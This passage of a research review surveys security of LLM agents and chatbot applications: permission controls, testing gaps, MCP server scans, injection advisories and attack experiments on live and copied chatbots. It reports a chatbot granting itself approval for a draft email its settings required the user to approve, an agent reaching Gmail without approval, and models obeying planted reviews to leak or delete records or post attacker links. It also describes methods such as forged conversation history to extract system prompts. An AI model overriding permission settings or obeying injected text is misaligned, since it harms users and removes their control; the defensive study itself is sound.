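| Claude (chatbot) | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each action | Under "Needs approval", it sometimes approved an action itself |
| Claude Cowork (desktop) | Requests during the task | Users couldn't withdraw folder access within the app, and old sessions kept it |
| ChatGPT (chat mode) | A request for every action covered by a permission | Users couldn't approve in advance or turn the requests off |
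| ChatGPT (agent mode) | No permission settings for its remote browser | It accessed Gmail without the approval that chat mode required |
| Codex (desktop) | Requests, or optional review by a model | The review was off by default, but applied to every tool once turned on |

The finding about the Claude chatbot is the most direct evidence of a gap between the answer and its enforcement. Although drafting emails was set to "Needs approval", the chatbot created a draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the action as needing no approval. The chatbot's explanation was that it had inferred permission from the user's request. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. The user had asked for the draft, so the harm was small. But a model that infers permission from text may also infer it from an attacker's text. Users could turn off this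 behaviour only by blocking the tool altogether.

ChatGPT's agent mode had a second route to Gmail through its remote browser. Chat mode asked before every Gmail action, but that rule didn't cover the browser. A user who had seen chat mode ask each time might assume that the rule applied however ChatGPT reached Gmail.

The researchers could not inspect the products' internal rules, and the companies may have changed them since. Five agents from two companies are too few to describe the industry. Yet both companies have large security teams, and their users still mostly had to choose between constant permission requests and letting a model decide for them.

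The 21 proposals are meant to avoid this choice, but they only partly succeed. Twelve reduce the effort of setting permissions, for example by accepting rules in ordinary language or predicting them from the task. Twelve enforce the rules without letting a model decide, and 11 express them formally so that a computer can check them for consistency. None does all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, although most of the commercial products allowed this.

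### From untrusted text to action

Of the risk scenarios that Dai and colleagues recorded, the most relevant to prompt injection is a path from untrusted text, such as a web page or tool result, to a later command, file change or disclosure. The reviewers recorded such a path in 45 of the 157 projects. Approval controls were visible in 39 of those 45 projects, permission policies in 27, secret management in 25 and domain limits in 24.

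The figure of 39 out of 45 doesn't establish that the approval step lies on the path in question. A project might require approval before running a command but not before opening a web address that contains stolen data. Even where the step is in the right place, the person approving may not see the hostile text that prompted the request.

The counts offer little evidence that these teams added approval because they had recognised the danger of hostile text. Approval was slightly less common in these 45 projects (86.7%) than in the projects with overlapping routes (93.4%), though with so few projects the difference could easily be chance. Teams may have added approval mainly to stop the agent's own mistakes, which is why many of those Pan and colleagues interviewed had restricted their agents.

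The figure of 45 is probably too low, because 119 of the 157 projects use browser sessions and most agents that browse the web will process text written by strangers. The reviewers may have recorded this scenario only where the path was especially clear.

### What the tests cover

Tests are better evidence of which dangers a team considered, because someone has to imagine a failure before writing a test for it. Dai and colleagues found four kinds of testing, and a project could have several.

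| Kind of test | Projects | Share of 157 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks and simulated attacks | 78 | 49.7% |
| Prompt injection, jailbreaks or other adversarial tests | 8 | 5.1% |

Conventional tests check basic functions, such as whether the program saves a setting or reads a tool's arguments correctly. Security tests check whether limits hold. Browser Use, for instance, tests whether an address with extra login text can get past its domain list. An attacker could put a trusted site's name in the login text while the browser goes to a different site. Evaluations give the agent a task and check what it does. Most of them evidently contain nothing hostile, since only eight projects had adversarial tests.

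Among projects where adversarial tests for untrusted text would be relevant, 97.8% had none. That percentage matches 44 of the 45 projects with a recorded path from untrusted text to action. The exception may be oh-my-claudecode, which Dai and colleagues use as an example of both the path and the tests. If so, the reviewers recorded no such path in the other seven projects with adversarial tests, which is another sign that 45 is an undercount.

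The tests in oh-my-claudecode check that the program always puts a fixed header at the start of the prompt, keeps system text, files and user text in order, and rejects suspicious file names. These tests are worthwhile because mistakes in assembling the prompt can break role boundaries, but they don't check whether the model obeys a hostile file. The 5.1% therefore includes tests of ordinary code, and the share of projects that try hostile text on the model may be smaller.

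Developers may know about prompt injection even if their repository has no test for it. They may try attacks by hand before a release, or keep their attack tests private. Some may assume that the model will eventually be fooled and test only the limits around it, in which case their projects would be among the 95 with security tests.

#### Where developers put their testing effort

*An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications built on them, which together contained over 126,000 distinct Python tests. The researchers read a sample of 377 tests from the frameworks and 382 from the applications, and recorded which part of the agent each one tested.

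Tools and similar resources, such as databases and document parsers, accounted for the largest share of tests, at 29.7% for frameworks and about 39% for applications. The model and its planning accounted for around 5% in each group, and prompts for about 1%, or roughly four tests per sample. The category that includes guardrails, login checks and rate limits was among the four most tested.

Hasan and colleagues attribute this partly to convenience. A tool gives the same result every time, while a model may word its answer to the same question differently, so comparing it with the expected answer can fail over harmless differences. Some developers use a second model to judge the answers, but this method appeared in only 1.1% of application tests. It is slower and costs money, and the researchers cite a benchmark in which a top model cost nearly $79 per 1,000 judgements.

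These percentages apply only to projects that have tests. The researchers kept only applications with at least two test files that followed Python's usual naming convention, which removed 705 of the 1,144 active projects they had at that point. Some of the removed projects may name their test files differently or write their tests in another programming language. Even so, the number removed suggests that the 87.3% among popular agents may be too high for less popular ones.

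A few large projects also dominate the application sample, since ten repositories supplied around 70% of the tests and the researchers sampled each project in proportion to its number of tests. The result therefore describes where most tests are, which may differ from what a typical team does. Labelling the tests also took some judgement. Two readers initially agreed only moderately on what a test was testing (kappa 0.52), and a third settled the differences.

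The low share of model tests matters less for security than it may seem, because a developer can replace the model with a stand-in that always gives a prepared answer. About a fifth of the application tests used stand-ins for some outside component. In the tent shop, the stand-in could request another customer's order or put a script in its reply. The test would then check that the order system refuses the request and that the page displays the script as harmless text. Such a test gives the same result every time and costs almost nothing to run. It shows what the application does after an attack on the model succeeds. Measuring how often attacks succeed requires trying them on the real model.

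Negative tests, which check that software handles bad input or errors properly, made up 27.4% of tests in agent frameworks and 22.9% in agent applications, compared with 8.1% in an earlier study of ordinary software. But Hasan and colleagues found that tests that systematically attacked the software with hostile input were rare. Most negative tests probably use the kind of bad input that a careless user or a broken service would produce.

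#### How much model-dependent code the tests reach

In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured whether tests reach the code that handles the model's output. They chose ten agents with at least 10,000 stars each, including OpenClaw, OpenHands and Browser Use. They used a program to trace the model's output through each agent's code and mark every line that depended on it, including the code that reads a tool request, decides whether to allow it and runs the tool.

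On average, the developers' own tests ran 44.3% of these lines and 41.2% of the branches, the alternative paths the code can take at a decision. Tests ran 92.8% of the lines in the coding agent Kimi Code, 56.7% in OpenClaw and 5.4% in RD-Agent, which automates research and development.

A test can run a line of code without checking what it does, so Xiong and colleagues also inserted small faults into the code and counted how many made a test fail. In the tent shop, such a fault might reverse the check that a refund has staff approval, which a good test suite would catch. The agents' tests caught an average of 33.6% of the faults.

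A list of a project's tests can mislead, because the project may test one boundary thoroughly and leave most of the surrounding code untested. Browser Use is one of the best examples of security testing in the study by Dai and colleagues, with specific tests for domains, passwords and private addresses. Yet its tests ran only 28.3% of the model-dependent lines and caught a quarter of the inserted faults.

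Xiong and colleagues conclude that developers test model-dependent code too little. Test coverage is low in absolute terms, but developers do not seem to neglect this code compared with the rest of their projects. Across whole projects, tests ran 49.5% of lines and 36.8% of branches. In the model-dependent code, they ran a slightly smaller share of lines but a larger share of branches. The code that guards tool use was generally among the better-tested parts, while the code that coordinates several agents was tested less. The average therefore probably understates how well developers test their security checks.

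The researchers also built a tool that writes tests for this code. It found 122 bugs in the agents, 88 of them previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper was submitted. The count was not limited to security bugs, and it is unknown how many of them an attacker could exploit.

### The servers that supply the tools

An agent team may test its own code well and still connect it to tools that strangers wrote. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, collected 1,899 open-source MCP servers in the first half of 2025. For the security analysis, they removed projects with fewer than ten stars and scanned the remaining 583 with SonarQube, a program that searches source code for known patterns of error. The scan applies the same checks to every project, whereas published advisories depend on someone reporting a flaw.

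SonarQube found vulnerabilities in 42 servers (7.2%). The most common problem, found in 3.6% of servers, was a password or key in the published code. Some of these appeared to be valid keys for OpenAI, Google and GitHub services. Anyone who copies a valid key can run up charges on the owner's account or read private code. Missing access controls were the next most common problem, at 1.4%. The scan found no vulnerabilities in the 61 servers that Anthropic's list classed as official.

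The servers may be unsafe for an agent to use despite their low rate of known errors, because SonarQube doesn't detect text that manipulates a model. In tool poisoning, for example, a server's description of a tool contains hidden instructions. Hasan and colleagues checked for this with a specialised scanner, mcp-scan, which required them to install and configure each server. They selected 83 servers at random and were able to scan 73.

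The scanner flagged possible poisoning in four servers (5.5%). With so small a sample, the true rate among the 583 could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. The numbers are too small to support the researchers' claim that poisoning is more common than exposed credentials. Some of the four cases may also be false alarms, since the researchers describe them only as potential poisoning.

While setting up the servers, the researchers noticed two risks that the scanner had missed. A server for Apple's Notes application required access to the whole disk to read the user's notes. Another, for the game-development program Godot, came with automatic approval for operations such as stopping a project. Both are examples of excessive agency, and both would be present before any attacker was involved. The scanner missed them because it reads the tools' descriptions, not the code behind them.

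Servers with at least ten stars received a median of 5.5 code changes a week, which Hasan and colleagues regard as healthy, but selecting for popularity probably makes these servers look better maintained than most. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) covered 8,401 projects from six online markets and classed over half as low-value or abandoned. A developer who picks a server from such a market may find that nobody maintains it.

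Source code also doesn't show how the owner runs a server. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a test of MCP servers on the public internet, found that 91.8% of those it audited did not use OAuth, a standard way to grant access to an online service. Missing OAuth is not always a flaw, since a server may check an access key instead or offer only public data. But the test also found 687 tools that could run shell commands without any access controls, which neither reason would justify.

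## Security advisories: what happens when model output is not checked

Security advisories show some of the dangers that a project's team did not think to test for, but only if someone found and reported the flaw. Several of the most serious advisories about LLM software describe the same mistake, in which a program runs or displays text from the model without checking it.

### How a reply becomes a command

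A model's reply is harmless text until the application passes it to a program that treats some text as instructions. A browser runs code between script tags, a database executes commands that begin with certain keywords, and a shell (the program that carries out typed system commands) starts a new command after a semicolon. An attacker may be able to get such text into the reply just by planting it in a product review that the model reads, such as a review of a tent.

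Suppose the tent shop adds three features. Staff can ask about sales in plain English, and the model writes the database query. Customers can save a packing list as a PDF, and the model writes the file name, which the server inserts into a shell command. The chatbot can also add up the weight of a customer's gear by writing a short Python program for the server to run. The model's output now goes to four places, which are the database, the shell, the Python interpreter and the chat window.

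| Destination | What an attacker could achieve | Standard fix |
|---|---|---|
| Database | A query that reads or deletes customer records | Parameters for single values; for whole queries, a read-only account that can see only the necessary tables |
| Shell | A second command after the file name | Starting the PDF program directly, without a shell, and an allow-list that rejects any file name with unexpected characters |
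| Code interpreter | A program that copies the server's passwords | A sandbox with no passwords in it and no network access |
| Web page | A script that runs in the customer's session | Escaping, so that the browser shows tags as text |

Each fix works for only one destination. Escaping a file name for a web page leaves the semicolon in place, which is why OWASP recommends encoding output according to where it will be used. Its guidance also covers e-mail templates, where unescaped output could aid phishing. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man advises developers never to pass model output to a shell or to functions that run text as code. That advice would rule out the shop's weight calculator, but an ordinary function that adds up weights would do the same job without giving an attacker code to rewrite.

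Some products need the model to write queries or code. For these, *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that turn questions into database queries, recommends read-only execution, sandboxing, and checking each query before it runs. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a comparison of web and LLM security, also recommends making the model reply in a fixed format such as JSON. This helps the application reject malformed replies, but a field meant for a name can still contain a script.

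Searching model output for dangerous words, which is many developers' first idea, works badly. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in the framework LlamaIndex, which ran model-written queries directly on the database SQLite. An attacker could therefore use SQLite's "attach" command to create files on the server. When the researchers asked an AI repair tool to fix the flaw, it blocked a list of words, which also stopped harmless queries that used "attach" as a name. LlamaIndex's developers instead used a SQLite feature that allows or denies each operation just before the database performs it.

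The other case is ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat interface that displayed model-written HTML with its sanitiser (a filter that removes scripts) turned off. The repair tool added escaping to the code that prepares ordinary messages, but messages that arrived already formatted skipped that code, so a script could still get through. The developers turned the sanitiser back on at the point of display, which every message has to pass through. A check belongs there for the same reason that the shop's refund check belongs in the payment function.

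Some harmful output contains nothing to escape. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes a public report about a real shop's chatbot that looked up orders by number. The tester asked for the contact details on somebody else's order, and the chatbot returned them. The order numbers had three fixed letters and six digits, so anyone could have tried them one by one. The lookup was a well-formed query for a real order, so only a check that the order belonged to the tester would have stopped it.

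### The attacks of 2023

Researchers demonstrated these attacks soon after developers began connecting chatbots to databases. Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, built a jobs website whose chatbot used LangChain and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. LangChain prompted the model to write a query in SQL, the usual database language, ran it, and had the model put the results into words. The chatbot's database account could read and change every table.

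With LangChain's standard prompt, a user could delete a table by typing the SQL command into the chat, or change another person's phone number by asking in plain English. The researchers then added rules to the prompt that forbade changing data or reading other people's records, but found wordings that got past both rules. Each attack worked in all 30 attempts. Because the researchers had picked the examples and set the model to vary its answers as little as possible, the results show that an attack that works can be repeated, not that an attacker's first try will succeed.

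They also planted text in the database that made the chatbot tell other users there were no jobs. The attack worked every time when LangChain allowed one query per question, and 60% of the time when it allowed several.

Pedro and colleagues proposed four defences: restricting the database account, rewriting each query so that it covers only the user's own records, having a second model look for attacks, and putting the user's data into the prompt in advance so that no query is needed. The first two are more dependable because they don't rely on a model's judgement.

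In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) studied a more dangerous destination for model output, the code interpreter. Remote code execution (RCE) means that an attacker can run their own code on somebody else's server. They wrote a program that searched 11 frameworks for paths from the functions developers normally call to functions that run code. They found 20 vulnerabilities, 19 of which allowed RCE, and the frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of the 20. Usually, the framework prompted the model to write a program and then ran it without checking it.

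PandasAI, a tool for asking questions about tables of data, had a sandbox that permitted only certain keywords and functions, but the researchers escaped from it using features built into Python. They also bypassed LlamaIndex's fix for one of its flaws by using an outside library.

The researchers then tried to attack 51 public applications and succeeded with 17, running code on 16 and manipulating the database of one. On 14 they could take lasting control of the server. The one-in-three success rate understates how exposed the relevant applications were, because 13 of the others did not work and 10 could not run code at all. Of the 20 applications that passed the initial test for running code, the researchers successfully attacked 16. However, they had looked for applications that used the risky functions or resembled those that did, so the result is weak evidence about LLM applications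 in general.

The researchers could identify a protection in only two of the 51. Both ran the model's code in the visitor's own browser, where an attacker could harm only their own computer. Liu and colleagues suggest that few developers do this because doing so makes pages load slowly and supports fewer libraries, or because they haven't thought about the danger.

### What newer models changed

The models in those experiments are long out of date. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested newer models with techniques similar to the 2023 database attacks. They had no success, and telling a model to ignore its previous instructions no longer worked reliably. However, they did not try to improve the prompts, which a determined attacker would do.

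Their main experiment used TicketOracle, a concert website they had built with deliberate flaws. Like the tent shop, it has a chatbot and customer reviews. The chatbot has one tool, which fetches any web address the model gives it. The server also has an administrative interface that requires no login but answers only requests from the server itself. A visitor can't reach this interface directly, but the chatbot's tool can because it runs on the server. Getting a server to make such a request on an outsider's behalf is called server-side request forgery.

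In April 2026, the researchers attacked seven models ten times each. They first typed their requests into the chat. They later planted the request in a review and used a stricter system prompt, which listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others.

| Model | Revealed private user records | Deleted records | Obeyed a planted review despite the stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
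| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The stricter prompt stopped every attack typed into the chat, but its effect on the planted review varied by model. With the stricter prompt, GPT-oss went from following the review's instructions five times to never, while Llama went from six times to ten. The planted text was disguised as an update to the list of permitted addresses, so the list may have made the disguise more convincing.

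The ten attempts took place in a single conversation, which makes them weaker evidence than ten attempts in separate conversations. A model that has complied or refused once may continue in the same way. Claude's refusals, for instance, shrank from long explanations to little more than a single word.

Even so, the large differences between models matter to a developer who hasn't fixed the flaw. The same application was safe from these particular attacks with GPT-5.2 and highly vulnerable to them with Llama. A team that tests with an expensive model and later switches to a cheaper one could expose a flaw that was there all along. The researchers prefer a fix that works with any model. The model names a concert, the application's code builds the address from a list of known concerts, and network rules stop the tool from reaching internal services.

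### What 295 advisories record

GitHub's advisory database lists many flaws in published packages. Shifat and colleagues searched the advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms such as "llm", "langchain" and "mcp". They found 295 advisories, affecting 133 packages. Of these packages, 84 existed mainly to run or coordinate LLMs, 16 often supported LLM applications without being made for them, and 33 had little to do with LLMs. About two-thirds of the advisories were rated high or critical in severity, and about four in five had a fix when the researchers collected them.

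These were the ten most common CWE types:

| Type of flaw | CWE number | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Code injection | 94 | 24 |
| Command injection | 77 | 22 |
| Unsafe deserialisation (loading stored data in a way that can run hidden code) | 502 | 22 |
| Operating-system command injection | 78 | 19 |
| Cross-site scripting (an attacker's script in a web page) | 79 | 19 |
| Path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) | 22 | 18 |
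| Text searches that certain input makes extremely slow | 1333 | 14 |
| Allocating resources without a limit | 770 | 12 |
| Uncontrolled use of resources | 400 | 11 |
| SQL injection | 89 | 11 |

All ten are older than LLM applications, and the researchers found no new type of coding flaw. Five are types of injection, as one would expect if unchecked model output were a common cause. But command injection can also come from an ordinary form field, and it gets the same label either way.

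Two of the researchers independently read a random 100 of the 260 advisories about packages connected to LLMs and matched them to categories in the 2025 OWASP list. Their agreement was good (kappa 0.76), and they settled the differences by discussion. They placed 37 of the advisories in more than one category.

Supply chain was the most common category, with 44 advisories, followed by excessive agency with 20 and prompt injection with 18. Sensitive information disclosure and unbounded consumption had 17 each, improper output handling had 12, and poisoning had 7. The supply chain count is probably high in large part because of the source, since almost any flaw in a package that other developers build on is a supply chain risk to them. No advisories fell under misinformation or system prompt leakage, but this means little. A false answer from a chatbot is rarely a bug in a particular version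 of a package, so few people would think to write an advisory about it.

Of the 12 advisories involving output handling, ten also involved prompt injection and eight also involved excessive agency. In one of them, an attacker's prompt shaped the arguments that the model gave to a tool, and the tool passed them on to be executed without any check. Checking the arguments would have stopped the attack even if the injection had succeeded.

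### Old flaws, or new routes to them

The researchers' main example is an advisory for spacy-llm, a package that connects language models to a text-processing library. The package uses template software to fill in the gaps in prompt templates. This software can also evaluate expressions, so a malicious expression can run code on the server. The advisory is correctly labeled CWE-94, code injection, so the maintainers know what to repair. According to Shifat and colleagues, the label does not record that the attack travels through prompt templates and model-generated content. A developer who uses the package has to work out from the description whether a stranger's text could reach the flaw.

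One can read the advisories as evidence that LLM applications have old flaws with known fixes. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian largely take this view. In their analysis of eight classic web flaws, the model usually carries an attack to a weakness already in the application.

Ma, Rong and colleagues collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components covered by Huntr, a site that pays people for finding flaws in AI software. Five security researchers read the records and reconstructed how each attack worked. Only 41 vulnerabilities, or 1.4%, required a language model to do something as part of the attack.

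The 1.4% figure is too low for a comparison with LLM applications, because Huntr also covers general machine-learning and computing software. The reviewers judged that 2,772 of the vulnerabilities had nothing to do with LLMs. Among the 116 that did, the model was necessary in 41, or 35%. The share was similar in the GitHub study, where 29 of the 100 advisories, allowing for overlaps, were labelled as involving prompt injection, output handling or excessive agency. The two studies used different criteria, so the match may be partly luck, but around a third seems more plausible for LLM packages than 1.4%.

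Those 41 vulnerabilities largely involve unchecked model output. In 20, software ran code or expressions that the model wrote, and in 7 it ran queries that the model wrote. Another 7 involved the model's choice of tools or arguments, 4 involved displaying its output, and 3 involved the code that interprets its replies. Just over half (51%) were rated critical, a larger share than in any other group the researchers compared. However, severity scores mainly reflect the damage a successful attack would do, so they may overstate the danger where current models usually refuse to write the malicious code.

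Attackers can also use the model to get past defences that would otherwise have been adequate. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that DeepSeek's chat website would run a script from the model's reply. He encoded the script as a string of letters and digits and asked the model to decode it, so a filter checking the user's message for script tags would have found none.

A more troubling example is a command-injection flaw in aws-mcp-server, which lets assistants control Amazon's cloud services. An attacker can exploit it without connecting to the server, by hiding an instruction in a code file. When a programmer's assistant reads the file and then uses the server for a harmless request, the model may add the attacker's command to that request. A developer might reasonably have overlooked this route and given the flaw a low priority, because people often run such servers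 on their own computers, where outsiders can't connect to them.

Developers could have prevented most of these 41 flaws by applying long-established defenses to everything the model produces. But a developer who has learned to distrust form fields and web requests may still treat the model's reply as the application's own text, and so not notice that it needs escaping. The repairs also took more work than might be expected for familiar kinds of flaws. The correct fixes changed a median of 43 lines when the model was part of the attack, compared with 14 for the other LLM-related flaws.

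### From packages to applications

Most of the packages in these studies are frameworks, libraries and tools that other developers build on, so their advisories would not cover a flaw in an individual application's own code, such as the tent shop's. A critical flaw in LangChain may affect thousands of applications, or very few if hardly anyone uses the vulnerable function. Packages that attract paid bug hunters will also have more advisories than equally flawed packages that nobody examines.

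Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) tried to connect the two levels in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*. They collected 3,859 applications from Hugging Face, read their lists of required packages, and traced those packages' own dependencies. They then looked up each package version in public vulnerability databases.

The search found 8,862 libraries and 1,229 known vulnerabilities, and 49% of the applications depended on at least one vulnerable library. In about 70% of those applications, the developer could have reduced the risk by installing an available update. The libraries with the most critical vulnerabilities included pillow, which processes images, and LangChain.

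Many of these applications are probably demonstrations or hobby projects. Nearly two-thirds had 50 likes or fewer, and image generation was the most popular category. A company with automatic updates might do much better. An attacker also may not be able to reach the flaw in a vulnerable library, because the application may never call the faulty code. The problem is mostly one of routine maintenance. Ma, Rong and colleagues went through the same 1,229 vulnerabilities and found that only 11 needed a language model for the attack.

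The researchers also searched discussion pages for problems with the applications themselves, and confirmed only 50. Four involved prompt injection, but most were ordinary security and privacy failures. In one case, a new user of Hugging Face's chat service found four conversations in their account that belonged to other people.

An ordinary flaw in a library can affect what the model does. Ji, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems*, triggered 52 known vulnerabilities in software that agents' tools rely on, each during an agent's task. In 51 cases, the flaw had a real effect, such as allowing a forbidden file to be read. The researchers wanted to know how far the effects would spread and arranged the conditions for each flaw, so the results don't show how often one would cause trouble in normal use.

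In 32 cases, the effect reached the text that the model reads. In 15, it entered the tool's result but disappeared before the model received it, and in 4 it never left the underlying software. The agent's own code stopped the effect in most of the remaining cases, removing sensitive text or fields in 9 and losing the information while converting an image or file in 6.

In the tent shop, a flaw in the order tool's database library might cause the tool to return another customer's address along with the right order. The model could then include that address in a correctly formatted reply, and escaping would not catch it. A wrapper that returns only the delivery date would prevent this leak, but it would not stop a flaw from changing the records. In 15 of the 51 cases that Ji and colleagues examined, the flaw had altered something outside the program, and hiding the result from the model would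 not have undone the change.

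## Tests of live applications: what was actually shipped

Advisories mostly describe flaws in packages, but teams can build the same package into their products in very different ways. A test of a running product shows how the chosen plugin, model, prompt and tools behave together. The tester needs neither the source code nor the team's cooperation. But attacking a live site could harm its customers, so careful researchers mostly observe live sites and try the attacks on a copy.

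### Seventeen plugins on ten thousand websites

The largest test of this kind is the study of chatbot plugins by Kaya and colleagues. They searched the plugin marketplace of WordPress, the most widely used software for building websites, and kept seven of the 116 results. They used search engines and comparison articles to find ten more plugins, all commercial, that work on any website. They left out enterprise products such as Zendesk and Intercom, which they considered less prone to these problems.

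Each plugin leaves a recognisable mark in a page's HTML. The researchers searched for these marks in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 10,417 websites with them in the August 2024 edition and 17,474 in the April 2025 edition. Most were small, but some belonged to local governments, universities and international airports.

The researchers visited 200 of the sites, chosen at random, and got answers from the chatbots on 125. Another 37 had a chatbot that failed, in 13 cases because the owner's OpenAI account had run out of quota. Owners who haven't noticed that their chatbot is down are probably not monitoring it for attacks.

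Kaya and colleagues installed all 17 plugins on a test website, filled it with product pages and inspected the traffic between the browser and the server. They found two design errors, which most makers of the affected plugins have not fixed.

### A history that the visitor can rewrite

Eight of the plugins, used by about 8,000 of the websites in the 2024 list, have the visitor's browser send the conversation history back with every message. None of the eight checks that the history is genuine, so a visitor can change what the chatbot supposedly said earlier. In seven of them, the visitor can also forge a system message.

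Web developers have long known not to trust data from the browser. The standard fixes are to keep the history on the server, or to have the server sign each message with a secret key and reject any message without a valid signature. Two of the 17 plugins each had more than ten CVE entries for conventional web flaws, so people had evidently been examining their security, yet the missing check went unnoticed for nearly two years.

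Owners were unlikely to notice an attack because none of the eight plugins' dashboards showed any sign of forged messages. An owner who read the logs would have seen an ordinary question followed by a strange answer.

### Reviews in the chatbot's knowledge

The second error affects 15 of the 17 plugins, which offer to collect text from the owner's website so that the chatbot can answer questions about it. The collecting program keeps all the visible text but strips out the HTML, the clearest sign of where the shop's description ends and a customer's review begins.

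The plugins gave this text different message roles. Seven used the highly trusted system role, four the assistant role and three the user role. Only one used the tool role, which is the right one for outside content, and it relied on OpenAI's own retrieval feature. The researchers couldn't see the role directly for most of the commercial plugins, so they asked the chatbot which role the text had arrived under. They repeated the test for five products and took the majority answer. The roles identified this way are somewhat less certain.

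To find out whether real shops were exposed, Kaya and colleagues randomly chose 100 shops with a working chatbot from the most popular plugin. Forty-one let customers post reviews or comments, and 36 displayed them on product pages. The researchers asked the chatbots at those 36 shops about particular customers' complaints, and 13 replied with details from the reviews.

That is 13% of the sample, but over a third of the shops that displayed reviews. With only 100 shops, the true share among shops using this plugin could be from about 7% to 21%. The count is also probably too low, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and several refused to discuss customers. The 13 shops had left open a route for hostile text, but the researchers planted none on these sites, so they did not measure how often it would have worked.

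To help shops keep reviews out of the chatbot's knowledge, the researchers built a tool that uses a language model to look for signs of text written by visitors, such as usernames and dates, in a page's structure. In a test on three pages from each of ten real shops, the tool found the visitor-written parts every time and raised one false alarm. It cost about five cents a page.

### How site owners set up their chatbots

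Kaya and colleagues also tried to obtain site owners' system prompts from 300 live sites that used the most popular plugin. Asking for the prompt directly worked on 1% of the sites. Adding a forged message to the unchecked history worked on just over half, and the two kinds of forged message together produced prompts from 219 sites, or 73%.

About 76% of the prompts were close to a default template, usually the plugin maker's own. Nearly all (97%) told the chatbot to turn away questions outside its subject. An owner who accepts a template also accepts its restrictions, so the 97% figure is better evidence that the template writers had thought about misuse than that the owners had.

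Of the templates, 36% told the chatbot to act as a friendly sales agent and set no firm limits, while 33% explicitly prohibited tasks unrelated to its role. The sites that did not reveal their prompts may have had stricter ones, so the full set of 300 could be somewhat better protected than the 219 that did. The researchers had no original prompts to check the collected texts against, so some may be paraphrases.

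The same plugin added tools in February 2025. By April, 144 of its chatbots had tools switched on, about 2% of the sites that used the plugin. The researchers could count them without sending any messages, because the plugin listed the active tools in the page's code, where an attacker could also read them. Forty-three chatbots could search the web, 40 could offer appointments through Calendly, and 10 could send notifications to the owner's Slack.

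Another 42 had custom tools, whose descriptions suggested order lookups, database access and password recovery. An attacker would most want to reach these tools, and nobody outside the companies knows how well the tools verify who is making a request. The researchers did not test them because a test might have reset a real customer's password.

### What stricter instructions prevented

Owners can easily change the system prompt, so Kaya and colleagues measured how much protection a better one gives. They built a copy of such a chatbot for a water bottle shop, using 35 product pages from a real manufacturer, and ran it on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models, which include GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. Newer models have since replaced them, so the success rates are dated, though the comparison between settings is probably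 less so.

The researchers used three system prompts based on those they had collected. The first was lenient, the second prohibited unrelated tasks, and the third also prohibited writing code. They tried each attack ten times per model and setting, both with an ordinary customer message and with a forged message that appeared to come from the chatbot.

In one attack, the attacker tried to make the chatbot write a computer program at the shop's expense. Another targeted the notification tool, which was supposed to alert a specific staff channel when a customer mentioned certain topics. The attacker tried to make it post a link of their choice in a channel that the whole organisation reads, where the link could be used for phishing. The table gives the average success rate across the 11 models.

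| System prompt | Writing code, ordinary message | Writing code, forged message | Misusing the tool, ordinary message | Misusing the tool, forged message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 10% | 59% | 37% | 48% |
| No unrelated tasks | 0% | 38% | 38% | 67% |
| No unrelated tasks, no code | 0% | 15% | 37% | 71% |

Stricter prompts clearly reduced how often the models wrote code, but they did not reduce misuse of the tool, which became more common when the attacker could forge messages. With forged system messages, which only the five OpenAI models accepted, the strictest prompt reduced code writing from 98% of attempts to 24%, but tool misuse rose from 30% to 60%.

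Kaya and colleagues conclude that the system prompt and the tool's instructions need separate protection. This makes sense, because a rule against unrelated tasks doesn't forbid sending notifications, which is part of the chatbot's job. But the gap in the rule doesn't explain why misuse increased.

The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. With ordinary messages, all three Google models and Claude 3.5 Haiku misused the tool every time, whatever the system prompt, while the other seven almost never did. Changing the model would have helped an owner more than improving the prompt.

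The researchers then had a language model rewrite the tools' instructions with explicit rules against hijacking, which reduced successful attacks by 40–75%. A change to the code would be more dependable. The notification tool let the model set both the channel and the topic. If the application fixed the channel and accepted only topics from a short list, even a hijacked model could not post the attacker's link.

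#### The planted comment

In another experiment, the attack came from a comment on a product page, not from the customer. When the customer asked about the product, the comment was meant to make the chatbot search the web for a rival brand and display the results.

With the lenient prompt, the attacks succeeded in about 41% of attempts when the application added the retrieved text to the end of the system prompt, and in 13% when it used the tool role. Four plugins, apparently including the two most popular, add the text to the system prompt. Putting tags around the text there to mark it as data lowered the rate only to 39%. Between 6% and 9% of attacks still succeeded when the application used both the tool role and a stricter prompt.

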